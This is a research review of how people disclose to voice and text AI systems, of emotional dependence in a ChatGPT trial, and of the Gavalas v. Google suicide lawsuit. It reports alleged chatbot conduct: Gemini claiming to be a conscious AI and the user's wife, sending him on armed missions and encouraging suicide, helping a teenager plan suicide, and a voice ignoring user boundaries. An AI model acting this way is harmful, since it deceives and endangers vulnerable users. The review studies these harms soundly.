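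### Machines that reveal something first

People often answer a confidence with one of their own, a habit psychologists call reciprocity. In *Intimate Exchanges*, Moon (2000) found that people also do this with computers. They were more likely to reveal intimate facts to a computer that had first revealed something about itself, and they opened up more when the questions moved gradually from casual to intimate. In a second experiment, an intimate exchange with a computer affected how people behaved in later interactions.

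*People Like Virtual Counselors That Highly-Disclose About Themselves*, by Kang and Gratch, describes Moon's computer interviewer as displaying only text, without a picture. Her result is therefore evidence that a machine can get people to disclose personal information by what it writes, without speaking.

Kang and Gratch tested reciprocity with a machine that did speak. They had 57 people talk to a virtual counsellor, a human figure on a large screen that nodded as people spoke. It asked ten increasingly personal questions in a recorded voice. One version of the counsellor said something about itself before every question. For example, it said it liked listening and had plenty of patience, then asked what people were proudest of in themselves. Another version made a few superficial remarks before the first three questions, and the third revealed nothing.

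Kang and Gratch found that people gave more moderately intimate answers to the counsellor that revealed the most about itself than to the other two versions, but there was no significant difference in highly intimate answers. People also felt more strongly that they were with somebody when they talked to that counsellor, rating the feeling 4.75 on an eight-point scale, compared with 3.32 for the one that revealed nothing. All three versions spoke, so the experiment can't show whether the voice helped.

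Ravichander and Black (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Self-Disclosure in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, tested reciprocity outside the laboratory with 1,507 people who had asked their Amazon Alexa device for a chat. The researchers randomly gave some users a bot that told personal anecdotes from the start, such as one about spending the day catching up with friends who had just got married. Others got a bot that revealed nothing at first and then only superficial things about topics such as films and television. Both versions ended with a free conversation in which the bot could reveal anything. Although users knew that the bot had no friends, those who got the more forthcoming version used about 50% more first-person pronouns and repeated more of the bot's words. These are only indirect signs of openness, since a person can say "I" often without revealing much.

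The more direct evidence comes from 319 conversations that users had rated. In these, people volunteered something about themselves in 24.3% of their turns after the bot had revealed something about itself, and in 10.5% of their other turns. The bot's questions may explain some of that gap, because it told its anecdotes at particular points, such as when it asked about the user's day. Across all 1,507 users the figures were 21.6% and 7.4%, but there a program classified users' remarks partly by whether the bot had just revealed something, which built some of the pattern into the results. The standard for a revelation was also low, since calling a film a favourite counted.

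*Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* reports that later findings on chatbots that disclose information about themselves are mixed. One such chatbot encouraged people to share deeper thoughts over time, while another made deep disclosures but did not create intimacy. *Personally speaking* reports that users told a voice assistant personal things even though it gave few social cues and revealed nothing about itself.

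A machine can also encourage people by seeming to listen, as GPT-Live does when it murmurs "mhmm". *A Robot That Listens* (2025) describes an experiment with about 60 people and three versions of a robot. One version gave no special signs of listening, another added short responses such as murmurs, and the third combined these with active listening. People rated the three robots differently as listeners, but the groups did not differ significantly in how much information, thought or feeling they revealed. A trend test found that people revealed steadily more information and feelings across the three versions, but the p-values of 0.049 and 0.046 are so close to the usual cut-off of 0.05 that this is a hint at most.

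### Speaking and typing

In *Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones*, Schober, Conrad and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 634 iPhone users to answer 32 questions from American social surveys either by text message or by speaking. Some had a human interviewer and others an automated one. People who texted reported more sensitive information. They also rounded their numbers less and were less likely to give the same response to a run of questions.

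People admitted more by text than by voice, whether the interviewer was human or automated. This is evidence against the idea that a human voice draws out secrets. Schober and colleagues think the texters were also more truthful, because earlier research found that people who report more embarrassing behaviour usually answer more accurately.

Several things may explain the gap. Other people can overhear a spoken answer, and a speaker has to find the words at once and can't delete them. Texters in the survey were more likely to be doing something else at the same time, and they took fewer turns over a longer period, so they could think about an awkward question before answering.

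Surveys ask for facts, though, while confiding in an assistant is more like a conversation. In a 2019 experiment, a conversational agent asked people questions that psychologists use to make strangers feel close. People who read the questions and typed their answers skipped more of the invasive ones than people who listened and spoke. But typing seemed to make people reveal more in the answers they did give.

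Hearing questions may therefore encourage people to disclose more, while speaking the answers may discourage them. A spoken question seems to call for a reply, and silence after it is awkward, whereas a reader can skip a written question without feeling rude. But typing lets people choose their words privately once they decide to answer. A system that asked questions aloud and took typed answers might elicit the most disclosure, though users would probably find it odd.

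How much someone reveals in total depends on both decisions. If she answers *n* personal questions and her answers score *r* on average for intimacy, the total is:

*n* × *r*

Suppose she answers nine of ten questions by voice, with an average score of 2, for a total of 18. By typing she answers only eight, but they average 2.5, for a total of 20, so typing has drawn out more. If the typed answers had averaged 2.2, the total would have been 17.6 and speaking would have drawn out more. In both cases, counting only skipped questions would favour voice, and grading only the answers would favour text.

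Skipping questions can also raise the average score by itself. If a participant skips questions when typing that she would have answered vaguely aloud, her remaining answers will average higher even though she has been no more open. That could account for some of the 2019 result.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) found a similar pattern over longer use. In its four-week trial, people who typed to ChatGPT revealed more than people who spoke to it, but those who spoke revealed more to an engaging voice than to a neutral one. An engaging voice may therefore narrow the gap between speech and typing.

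People also say they would rather tell a machine things in writing. Iglesias and Packard (2023), in *Text vs. Voice*, asked 251 people to imagine setting up an account with an online grocer. An AI assistant greeted them in text or in a somewhat mechanical voice from Google Translate, and they rated how likely they would be to tell it about themselves. The average was 4.21 out of 7 for text and 3.78 for voice. The result held when the researchers excluded 54 people who failed a check on which version they met, and when they controlled for how self-conscious participants were in public.

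Iglesias and Packard suggest that people see writing as natural to machines and speech as natural to humans, so a talking machine seems to be imitating a human. If so, a more lifelike voice might make people more reserved, since it is a better imitation. The study used only one synthetic voice, so it didn't test this. The participants also never had to reveal anything, so their ratings are weaker evidence than transcripts would be.

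### People, robots and smart speakers

Laban, George and colleagues (2020), in *Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech*, varied the listener while participants always spoke. In three experiments at the University of Glasgow, each participant talked to a man, a small humanoid robot called NAO and a Google Nest Mini smart speaker. Each listener asked scripted questions about everyday life, such as work, money, friends and health. The man, one of the experimenters, also controlled both machines from outside the room, but participants believed the machines worked by themselves.

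The table shows the average number of words per answer, followed by people's own ratings, from 1 to 7, of how much they had revealed.

| Listener | First experiment (26 people) | Second experiment (27 people) | Third experiment (61 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 132 words; 3.8 | 89 words; 4.1 | 127 words; 3.6 |
| Robot | 97 words; 3.3 | 46 words; 3.9 | 86 words; 3.3 |
| Smart speaker | 90 words; 2.8 | 47 words; 3.0 | 85 words; 3.0 |

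People said more to the human than to either machine, although in the first experiment the difference in length could easily have been due to chance. Their answers to the robot and the smart speaker were almost the same length every time, but they felt they had told the robot more, and in the second experiment this difference was statistically significant. The robot's body may therefore have had more effect on how much people thought they had revealed than on how much they said.

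The human had an advantage because he could nod and look interested, though he stayed silent while people answered. The machines also had an advantage, because Laban and colleagues told participants that nobody would actively listen in while they talked to a machine, which should have made them feel safer.

A longer answer isn't necessarily a more intimate one. People might give a human listener more background because the listener seems able to follow it, and keep their answers short for a machine they expect to misunderstand them. The 2020 smart speaker gave them reason to expect this, since it acknowledged answers only with set phrases like "Okay, I see". A current speech model can ask a sensible question about what someone has just said, which might lead to longer answers.

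Chiang, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics to a Human, a Robot*, reanalysed the same recordings and found that people talked about much the same things whoever was listening. The researchers used a language model to represent the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers, then grouped similar answers into three themes per experiment, such as family relationships or budgeting. Within each theme, the shares of answers given to the human, the robot and the speaker did not differ significantly. This similarity in themes does not show that people confide equally in humans and machines.

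But the experimenters had chosen the topics and assigned them to the listeners at random. People asked about money talked about money, whoever the listener was, so the themes were bound to be fairly similar across listeners. Suppose one man tells the human that he is £8,000 in debt and hiding it from his wife, and another tells the smart speaker that he tries to be careful with money. Both answers would probably be classed as budgeting. The analysis is evidence that people don't change the subject when they talk to a machine, but they could still say less about it.

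Other research has found that people prefer to tell some things to a machine. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (Cox, 2025), a short review of research on conversational systems, describes a study in which people were more likely to reveal shame to a voice without a body than to an on-screen character or a human interviewer. Cox thinks a fear of judgement explains many of the conflicting results. Human-like features can make a system seem more present, and people may then feel that it is judging them. In Cox's own work, people who used a chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations said they did not feel judged, and one compared using it to writing a journal.

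The subject matter could therefore explain why Laban's participants preferred the human. People enjoy telling an attentive person about their hobbies and have little to fear. The woman with the drinking problem has more to fear from a person, so she might tell a machine what she would hide from her doctor. If so, a very human-like voice could make her less open about her drinking and chattier about everything else. To test this, researchers would need to vary both the realism of the voice and the shamefulness of the questions in the same experiment.

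Most of the experiments with robots and speakers also lasted only one session. Chiang and colleagues cite studies in which people revealed more to a robot over repeated meetings, and others in which lonely or stressed people told robots more. Lonely people who talk to an AI voice every night may therefore reveal more than students did in a half-hour session in a soundproof room.

### What people expect to stay private

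People expect more privacy for what they say than for what they type. *Speaking in Private*, an article in *Management Science*, reports three studies with this result. People seem to expect this partly because they feel more strongly that spoken words belong to them. For most of history, speech vanished once spoken, and people may treat it as if it still does, even though a company can store a recording as easily as a typed message.

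These expectations could make people either more or less open. Someone who assumes that a company will treat her spoken words as private may speak freely, while someone who wants that privacy but doubts she will get it may say less, or type instead. *Speaking in Private* doesn't settle which is more common, because it concerns what people expect to happen to information they reveal. It does suggest that people would object more if a company used a spoken confession to choose their advertisements than if it used a typed one.

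Similarly, the marketing researchers Johann Melzner, Andrea Bonezzi and Tom Meyvis set out a framework in *Information Disclosure in the Era of Voice Technology* in which talking to a device can make people more or less likely to choose to reveal something, according to MedBound Times' *How Voice Technology Influences What We Reveal About Ourselves*. The experiments above suggest that speech should bring out more when a question is hard to ignore and nobody else is in the room, and less when others can hear or when the speaker needs time to word an embarrassing answer.

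Bonezzi thinks that information people give by voice needs stronger protection than information they type. He and his colleagues want policymakers to guard against features of voice systems that might mislead people into revealing more. But they also advise marketers on how to overcome people's reluctance to reveal things aloud, so companies could use the same analysis to collect the information that regulators want to protect.

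### What the voice gives away

Melzner and his colleagues distinguish what people choose to say from what the sound of their speech reveals anyway. A typed question about ibuprofen contains only words, while a spoken one also carries clues to the speaker's identity, ethnicity, personality, emotions and health. Background noise can indicate where she is and what she is doing. The microphone may also pick up people who haven't agreed to talk to an AI, such as a crying child or a husband on the telephone.

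Typed words also contain such clues. *Personally speaking* reports that human raters could infer many characteristics of a speaker from what they revealed on a single occasion. But people can reread a message and remove a telling detail, and they have much less control over a tremor in the voice. If the woman asking about ibuprofen has been drinking, she can choose not to say so, but she may slur her words.

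The system might also misinterpret slurred speech, since people slur their words when they are exhausted or have just been to the dentist. Melzner and his colleagues list industry patents for extracting information about consumers from audio. The patents show that companies want to make such inferences, but not that the methods work well.

Even an accurate method will be wrong about many people if the condition it looks for is rare. Suppose a share *b* of users have a condition, and a program recognises it correctly in a share *s* of them. It also correctly clears a share *c* of the users who don't have it. The chance that a user it flags really has the condition is:

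*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*))

Suppose a program for detecting depression correctly classifies 80% of people with the condition and 80% of people without it. If 50 out of 1,000 users are depressed, it flags 40 of them, along with 190 of the 950 who aren't. Only 40 of the 230 people it flags, or 17%, are depressed.

This would be useless as a diagnosis, and unfair if an insurer relied on it, but an advertiser doesn't need to be right about each person. Flagged users are more than three times as likely to be depressed as users in general, which might be enough to justify showing them a particular product. Poor accuracy therefore protects users less than one might hope, because the company can profit from a guess that is usually wrong, and the people it misjudges may never find out.

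Accuracy can also suffer because people speak differently to machines. Chiang and colleagues cite research in which people spoke more loudly and slowly to Siri and Alexa, apparently to make themselves understood. A program trained to recognise anger from conversations between humans might mistake this for irritation.

In Laban and colleagues' third experiment, people spoke to the robot at an average pitch of 268 hertz, compared with 212 to the human and 211 to the smart speaker. Chiang and colleagues think people adapted to the robot's childlike body, much as adults raise their pitch when talking to children. Some of the difference may be measurement error. The joints of the robot, a NAO, make noise that microphones can pick up. The gap in pitch between the robot and the smart speaker grew from 21 hertz in the second experiment to 57 in the third, the first in which the experimenters programmed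 the robot to nod while people talked. They filtered out noise and checked a sample of the recordings, but the jump is large enough to be suspicious. If the robot's motors did affect measurements in a soundproof laboratory, software analysing someone's voice in a kitchen with the radio on could make larger errors.

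## Emotional dependence over weeks of use

Most experiments so far lasted a single session, so they can't show whether users would start coming back every night and feel uneasy when they couldn't. In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, the first ChatGPT model to take in and produce speech directly, OpenAI warned that a human-like voice could make users more likely to attribute human traits to the model and rely on it emotionally.

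OpenAI had little evidence of emotional dependence at the time. Some early testers had talked to the model as if they shared a bond with it, and one remarked that this was their last day together. That remark is weak evidence of dependence, because people also say fond goodbyes to places they don't depend on. OpenAI thought such remarks looked harmless but wanted to know how these feelings would develop over longer periods. Some news coverage was less cautious, and *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o's emotional impact* (2024) said that the model could make users emotionally dependent.

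The system card also suggested that users may come to depend on a model, whether it speaks or writes, because it remembers details about them and gets things done for them. OpenAI thought lonely people might benefit from talking to a model, while others might neglect healthy relationships because they felt less need for company.

### A four-week trial

Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI then tested the effects of voice by asking 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). In this trial, as described in the previous section, people who typed revealed more than people who spoke.

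The researchers randomly assigned participants to type, to talk to a neutral voice or to talk to an engaging one. Both voices came from GPT-4o, with different written instructions that made the neutral one more professional and the engaging one more responsive and expressive. Participants who talked were also randomly assigned either a male-sounding voice called Ember or a female-sounding one called Sol.

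Fang and colleagues also varied what participants talked about. Some could discuss anything they liked, while others got a daily topic that was either personal, such as what they were most grateful for, or impersonal, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. About 70% of the participants had never used ChatGPT's voice feature, and about 72% had never used a companion chatbot.

Participants filled in questionnaires on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use" (compulsive or excessive use with bad consequences). The table gives the average daily use of each version and how its users' scores differed from those of text users at the end of the trial. The differences are between people who had similar scores at the start and spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT.

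| Version | Minutes a day | Emotional dependence | Problematic use | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 | – | – | – |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 | −0.11 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

People who talked to ChatGPT therefore ended up slightly less dependent on it than people who typed, and those who heard the more expressive voice ended up least dependent. This is the opposite of what one would expect from OpenAI's warning. But the differences are tiny. The largest, 0.11 points, is less than 3% of the five-point dependence scale's range.

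These effects are probably also less certain than the paper's p-values suggest. The neutral voice's effect of −0.07 has a p-value of 0.0002, which implies a standard error of about 0.02. A rough calculation from the spread of people's scores, with about 327 people in each group, gives a standard error about twice as large. At that size, the neutral voice's advantage would narrowly miss statistical significance, but the engaging voice's would remain significant.

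Fang and colleagues first measured dependence and problematic use after participants had used the chatbot for a week. This was sensible, because people can't easily say how much they would miss something they haven't tried. But if an engaging voice made people more dependent in the first few days, adjusting for starting scores would have removed some of that effect. The table therefore shows what changed between the first week and the fourth.

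### The extra minutes

Holding time constant when comparing voice with text could hide the main way in which a voice does harm. People spent longer with ChatGPT when it spoke, and people who spent longer with it ended up more dependent. If an engaging voice keeps people talking and the extra talking makes them dependent, the comparison leaves out that harm.

Suppose *v* is the difference in dependence between voice and text for people who spend equal time, *m* is the number of extra minutes a day that people spend with the voice, and *t* is the rise in dependence for each extra minute. The whole difference between the two groups is then:

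*v* + *tm*

For the engaging voice, *v* is −0.11 and *m* is 1.81. Fang and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.10 for daily time, but the main text doesn't state its units. If it is the effect of one extra minute, the whole difference is −0.11 + 0.18, or about +0.07, so people with the engaging voice would end up more dependent than people who typed. If it is the effect of one standard deviation, which researchers often report instead, and the standard deviation were three minutes, *t* would be about 0.03 and the whole difference about −0.05, so people with the engaging voice would still end up less dependent.

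This calculation also assumes that time causes dependence, which the trial can't establish because people chose how long to talk. A simpler approach would be to compare the three groups' final scores without adjusting for time. Random assignment makes that comparison fair, and the result would include any effect of the extra minutes. The paper's headline results don't include this comparison, so they don't show whether giving someone a talking ChatGPT instead of a text-only one makes them more or less dependent.

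The extra minutes may not mean that people enjoyed the voice more. Listening to an answer takes longer than reading it, although typing a question takes longer than asking it aloud. Average use was also low compared with talking to a companion chatbot every night. Over the 28 days, people with the engaging voice spent an average of less than three hours with ChatGPT, and people who typed spent about two. The typists' average was below the five minutes a day that the researchers had asked for.

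### What the voices said

The trial also can't separate the effect of a voice's sound from the effect of its words. Participants who typed used standard ChatGPT, while both voices ran on special instructions that changed what the model said as well as how it said it. Fang and colleagues used a language model to classify the replies and found that the three versions differed a good deal.

| Share of the chatbot's messages | Text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
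|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed empathy | 47% | 29% | 43% |
| Validated the user's feelings | 15% | 9% | 11% |
| Ignored the user's boundaries | 3% | – | 14% |
| Failed to offer support | – | 13% | 8% |

The text version also reminded people of the value of human relationships more often than either voice did, in 23% of its messages. Even so, people who typed ended up slightly more dependent than people who talked, at least when Fang and colleagues held usage time constant.

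Fang and colleagues suggest that text users became more dependent than voice users because their conversations were more emotional. Text users shared more problems, sought more support, and revealed about as much about themselves as the chatbot did about itself, whereas voice users revealed less than the chatbot did. The researchers also wonder whether people who read replies can imagine whatever voice suits them, while people who hear replies are limited to the chatbot's voice.

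People disclosed more information and thoughts to the engaging voice than to the neutral one, but shared similar amounts of feeling with both. This may be because the engaging voice sounded happier, and someone who has had a bad day might not want to describe it to a cheerful voice. People using the engaging voice also made more small talk, while those using the neutral voice asked for more advice.

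Interruptions may explain the high figure for ignored boundaries. Fang and colleagues suspect that the voice sometimes cut people off before they had finished a thought. Someone who paused while talking about something painful could easily get a reply too soon. This should happen less with full-duplex models such as GPT-Live. If interruptions discouraged people, a voice that waits could lead to more emotional conversations than the trial did, and perhaps more dependence.

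### Heavy use

Longer daily use was associated with more loneliness, less time with other people, more dependence and more problematic use in all three versions (text, neutral voice and engaging voice). The advantages of voice shrank as use increased. Longer use was associated with a steeper fall in socialising and a steeper rise in problematic use for the neutral voice than for text. Fang and colleagues report no such significant result for the engaging voice.

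Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the results don't show that half an hour a day with a flat voice is bad for people. Someone whose friends have moved away may talk to ChatGPT for longer because she is seeing fewer people, in which case the chatbot didn't cause her to see fewer people. Adjusting for how sociable she was at the start doesn't account for changes in her life during the month. Fang and colleagues note that loneliness and problematic internet use seem to make each other worse, and the same could be true of loneliness and chatbot use.

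The trial also had few heavy users. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, with most near the low end of the range and the highest at 27.65. Estimates of what happens at 20 minutes a day are therefore based on a small number of people, and the trial has no data on people who talk to an AI for three hours every evening.

If the neutral voice did cause the poor results linked to it, the reason may be what it said more than how it sounded. It failed to offer support more often than the engaging voice did, and it missed signs of distress slightly more often. A person who keeps returning to a cold listener might come away feeling worse and have less energy for friends. These results give some reason to doubt that a flatter voice is safer for heavy users, but a voice with a flat tone and kind words might have done well.

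### Who became dependent

People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. Among people who used ChatGPT for longer each day, dependence rose more steeply for those who discussed impersonal topics than for those who chose their own. Fang and colleagues suggest that some people come to rely on a chatbot for decisions and problem-solving instead of comfort, and lose confidence in managing without it.

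People who scored high on dependence after the first week tended to score lower by the end, as people with very high scores usually do when they retake a questionnaire. That tendency affects all versions alike, so it can't explain why these people ended up less dependent with the engaging voice than with text, but novelty might. Most participants had never used the voice feature, so their enthusiasm for a lively voice could have peaked in the first week and faded as they got used to it. If so, a one-week study would have overstated the danger.

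The sex of the voice may matter more than whether there is a voice. People who heard a voice of the opposite sex (Sol for men, Ember for women) ended up 0.17 lonelier and 0.16 more dependent than people who heard a voice of their own sex. Fang and colleagues treat this as exploratory, along with their other findings about individuals. But they assigned the voices at random, so this comparison is less likely than the others to reflect pre-existing differences. The main reason to doubt it is that they tested many characteristics, and some would probably have come out significant by chance.

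Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it at the end of the study. Most researchers study these two outcomes separately. Trust in an assistant's answers might lead people to rely on it for other things, or people who have become attached to it might judge it generously. Fang and colleagues measured trust only at the end, so they can't tell which came first.

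Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can show how versions of ChatGPT compare but not whether any of them was good or bad for people. On average, participants became very slightly less lonely over the month and spent slightly less time with others. Holidays or the season could account for both changes.

Four of the paper's eleven authors worked at OpenAI, and a companion study drew on the company's own records. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang and colleagues (2025) automatically searched millions of real conversations for signs of emotion and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges, and very heavy users reported more signs of dependence. Unlike the trial's participants, these people could use ChatGPT however and for as long as they liked, but they also chose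 whether to talk or type. People who already want company may be more likely to choose voice, so the records can't show whether voice made anyone dependent.

### Attachment, addiction or habit

Fang and colleagues say that severe forms of emotional dependence involve "pathological bonding" and addictive dependence. The participants' scores were far below these levels. After the first week, they averaged 1.45 for emotional dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, on scales whose lowest possible score is 1.

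Psychologists usually want evidence that people have trouble stopping an activity and continue although it is harming them before calling it an addiction; the time spent on it is not enough. Fang and colleagues cite research on online games in which deeply involved players had better psychological outcomes than lonely people who played more casually. Similarly, a widower who chats to an assistant for an hour each evening and then phones his daughter may enjoy the chats without being addicted to them.

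Psychologists describe attachment, such as a child's to a parent or one partner's to another, as a bond with a particular individual whom the attached person turns to for comfort and can't replace with someone else. People can need a chatbot without this kind of bond. Someone who has written every work email with ChatGPT for a year could truthfully say that she needs it and would be upset to lose it, just as she might about her car. Impersonal conversations may have been associated with more dependence among heavy users because the questionnaire could be measuring how much they would miss a useful tool.

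Some evidence from companion apps does look more like attachment. Fang and colleagues describe research on Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend or partner, in which dependent users often felt that the chatbot had needs and emotions they had to look after. In the ChatGPT trial, too, participants who thought the chatbot shared their emotions were slightly more dependent at the end. A voice that sounds hurt or lonely might well strengthen such a belief, but neither voice in the trial had instructions to sound needy.

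Low average scores are only partly reassuring, because a few people can be severely dependent even when the average is low. If 27 people out of 1,000 went from the bottom of the dependence scale to the top and nobody else changed, the average would rise by about 0.11, the same size as the largest difference between voice and text. A small shift in everyone's answers would raise the average by the same amount but matter much less. To distinguish these two cases, researchers would need to report how many people in each group scored high.

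Researchers would also do better to observe real separations than to ask users about imaginary ones. OpenAI's planned removal of ChatGPT's two older voice options would be a good opportunity. Users attached to a particular voice would probably mind losing it even if the replacement works better, while users who only want a convenient tool would probably be content with the new one after a few days.

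### *Gavalas v. Google*

The most serious claims about AI voices and emotional dependence come from a lawsuit. On 4 March 2026, Joel Gavalas sued Google in a federal court in California over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Florida who took his own life in October 2025. Fortune (2026) describes the case as the first of its kind against Gemini, Google's chatbot. The account below is based on the family's allegations, which Google has asked the court to dismiss.

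Jonathan Gavalas began using Gemini in August 2025 for help with writing and shopping, according to The Guardian's *Google faces lawsuit after Gemini chatbot allegedly instructed man to kill himself*. Google then introduced an updated voice feature, Gemini Live, which could detect emotions and respond in a more human-like way. That night Gavalas told the chatbot that it was "kind of creepy" and "way too real". His family says the chatbot's tone changed after he started using Gemini Live, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*.

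Over the next two months, the complaint alleges, the chatbot called itself his wife, sent him on armed "missions" near Miami's airport and finally encouraged him to take his own life. AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* reports that the family also claims Google built the voice features to make people talk for longer. Fang and colleagues' participants spent longer with voices than with text, so it is plausible that voices have this effect. Their study doesn't show whether Google intended it or whether the extra time harmed this user.

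The timing suggests that the voice mattered, but AI Law Wiki reports that Gavalas also upgraded to a more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, at about the same time, in August 2025. According to the complaint, the chatbot began calling itself "Xia" and claiming to be a conscious superintelligence after that upgrade. A more capable model could sustain a more convincing story even without a voice.

The complaint also blames features other than the voice. Particle.news' *Father Sues Google, Alleging Gemini Led Son to Suicide After Real-World 'Missions'* lists memory and role-playing among the features that allegedly deepened Gavalas's attachment. Memory would let a story continue from one day to the next, and role-play would give the chatbot a character to maintain. Google has said the chats belonged to a long fantasy role-play, according to Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful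 Death Lawsuit*. Gavalas's state of mind also matters, since his father describes him as a vulnerable user. Nobody can know how Gavalas would have responded to the same words on a screen.

His use of voice is also weak evidence that the voice contributed to the harm. Most people who used the Gemini app in 2026 spoke to it. If that was already true in 2025, most users who came to harm would have been voice users even if the voice made no difference.

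Lawyers have made similar allegations about a chatbot without mentioning a voice. In November 2026 the EdTech Law Center, a law firm that represents families, sued Google on behalf of a 13-year-old girl who had used Gemini in Google's search engine on a school laptop. *Emma v. Google* (EdTech Law Center, 2026) alleges that she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with the chatbot and couldn't stop, and that it helped her plan her suicide. If these claims are true, someone can become dangerously dependent on a chatbot through messages, though a voice might make such dependence more likely or stronger.

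Google says in *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. It also says it designed Gemini not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm, but that AI models aren't perfect. The complaint alleges that his account triggered 38 warnings about sensitive content and that Google never stepped in.

Hotline referrals could have helped, but telling Gavalas that Gemini was an AI may have corrected very little. According to the complaint, the chatbot had told him that it was a conscious AI and that it loved him, and a notice that it was an AI is consistent with that story. To contradict the story, Gemini would have had to say that it wasn't conscious in the way it had claimed, that the missions were invented and that it wasn't his wife.

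The legal argument depends on a distinction that also troubles researchers, between how a system is built and what it says. Google moved to dismiss the case in May 2026. According to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026), it argued that the family's complaints about Gemini's design are really about its words, and that the law on defective products fits physical goods better than ideas. The family replied that Gemini's output isn't speech, and that free-speech law doesn't entitle a company to sell a dangerous product just because the product imitates human language, as MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026) reports.

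Google filed its reply in July, and its motion to dismiss appears to be still undecided. According to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026), the company argued that nobody can sue over a "hazard" that lies in the words and ideas people exchange with a general-purpose AI. A voice that responds to a user's mood is harder to describe as words and ideas alone. If the case goes ahead, Google may have to produce records of how Gavalas used Gemini Live and what the company knew about its effects. Those records might show how much of the relationship took place by voice, which is unclear from public accounts.

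## Design choices that could reduce the costs

Designers can change how a talking AI sounds, what it tells users about itself, and how easily users can check its answers. There is little evidence that a more robotic voice would stop people from following bad advice. Truthful answers about what the AI is, clear statements of doubt, and sources that users can check look more promising, but most of the evidence for these measures comes from text rather than voice.

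### A plainly machine-like voice

A designer could make a voice sound so artificial that users never forget they are talking to a machine. *Promoting xenomorphic patient-facing AIs* (Milford, Herger and colleagues, 2025) goes much further, proposing that medical AI systems that deal directly with patients be "xenomorphic", or alien. Its example has scaly skin, three eyes and four arms, and speaks fluently in a voice nobody would mistake for a person's.

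Milford and colleagues think it is a mistake for developers to copy what makes people trust a doctor, such as a white coat or a smile. Developers are tempted to do so because good relationships with doctors improve patients' health. But the paper holds that part of what a sick person needs is another human being who also knows illness and death, and that an imitation could draw patients away from doctors without meeting that need. It adds that human-like designs carry over prejudices about who looks trustworthy, and that nearly human machines repel people. It compares a distinctly non-human adviser to a therapy dog, which comforts patients without competing with their doctor.

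The paper has no data, and its point about repulsion is weak for voices, since there is little sign of an uncanny valley in speech. The worry about confusing machines with medical staff is more convincing on a phone line, where a patient could mistake a lifelike voice for a nurse's. The comparison with therapy animals also shows a limit of the proposal, because people become deeply attached to dogs. An alien voice might keep users from mistaking the machine for a person but still leave them emotionally dependent on it. Milford and colleagues accept that people would probably attribute a mind to an alien too, and that some might use it in place of a doctor.

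A machine-like voice may not reduce overreliance. In the symptom-checker experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, human-like and machine-like voices swayed people about equally. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) describes an experiment in several countries in which a more human-like chatbot seemed more human to users in every country but raised trust only in some groups. Removing human-like features therefore probably won't reliably lower trust.

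A robotic voice can also be harder to understand, as it was in the experiments with meals and Battleship. This matters most to people with hearing loss and people who can't read well enough to use a written version. Mishearing a dose can be as dangerous as being told the wrong one. But an artificial voice can still be clear. Many blind people use plainly synthetic screen readers at speeds that other listeners can't follow. A designer could keep the clear pronunciation of a modern voice and change only its timbre.

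Blind users have another reason to care about these choices because, as *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026) notes, they have fewer immediate ways to check what a voice agent tells them about their surroundings. If an agent wrongly says that a bottle contains ibuprofen, a robotic tone doesn't give a blind user a new way to discover the error.

Patients tend to want conversational agents to seem human. *Factors Influencing the Acceptability, Acceptance, and Adoption of Conversational Agents*, a review of health research, reports that human-like qualities were a critical influence on patients in 49 of 73 studies. Patients wanted a system to be warm, funny and caring, and many came to call it a friend. *The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues on Patients' Perceived Anthropomorphism* advises designers to add greetings, thanks and smiles, partly because these may reduce patients' concerns about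 privacy. That benefit is doubtful, because patients who worry less are no safer if the company still stores the same recordings.

People may stop using a voice they dislike, which would be a loss where the advice is good and doctors are scarce. The case for a machine-like voice is therefore strongest when the main danger is that listeners will mistake the AI for a person, as in an unexpected phone call.

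### Telling people that the speaker is an AI

A spoken notice that a voice is AI directly addresses the mistake of taking it for a human. On the phone, the notice seems to matter mainly to people who had made that mistake. But Gausen and colleagues point out that businesses can omit it and fraudsters certainly will. Developers can also hide a watermark, an inaudible signal, in synthetic speech, but software can't yet detect one reliably during a live call. Gausen and colleagues therefore want developers to train models to say that they are AI whenever a user asks directly.

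The rule allows role-play. An AI companion can answer "Are you my girlfriend?" in character, because the question is about a role. It has to drop the character if the user asks whether it is human, or wants to check that it's "still an AI". It doesn't have to correct someone who asks about its childhood or how many cats it has. This last exemption seems too broad, because a lonely caller who hears a detailed account of a childhood has good reason to believe she is talking to a person, and may never think to ask.

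Gausen and colleagues tested whether existing models followed such a rule. They asked six models about their identity by text, using 20 wordings of the question under 35 sets of instructions, ten times each, for a total of 7,000 cases per model. They also tested two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Hume's EVI, by speech. Asking the questions in six synthetic voices raised the total to 42,000 cases per model. Evasive answers counted as failures. The table shows the results for text.

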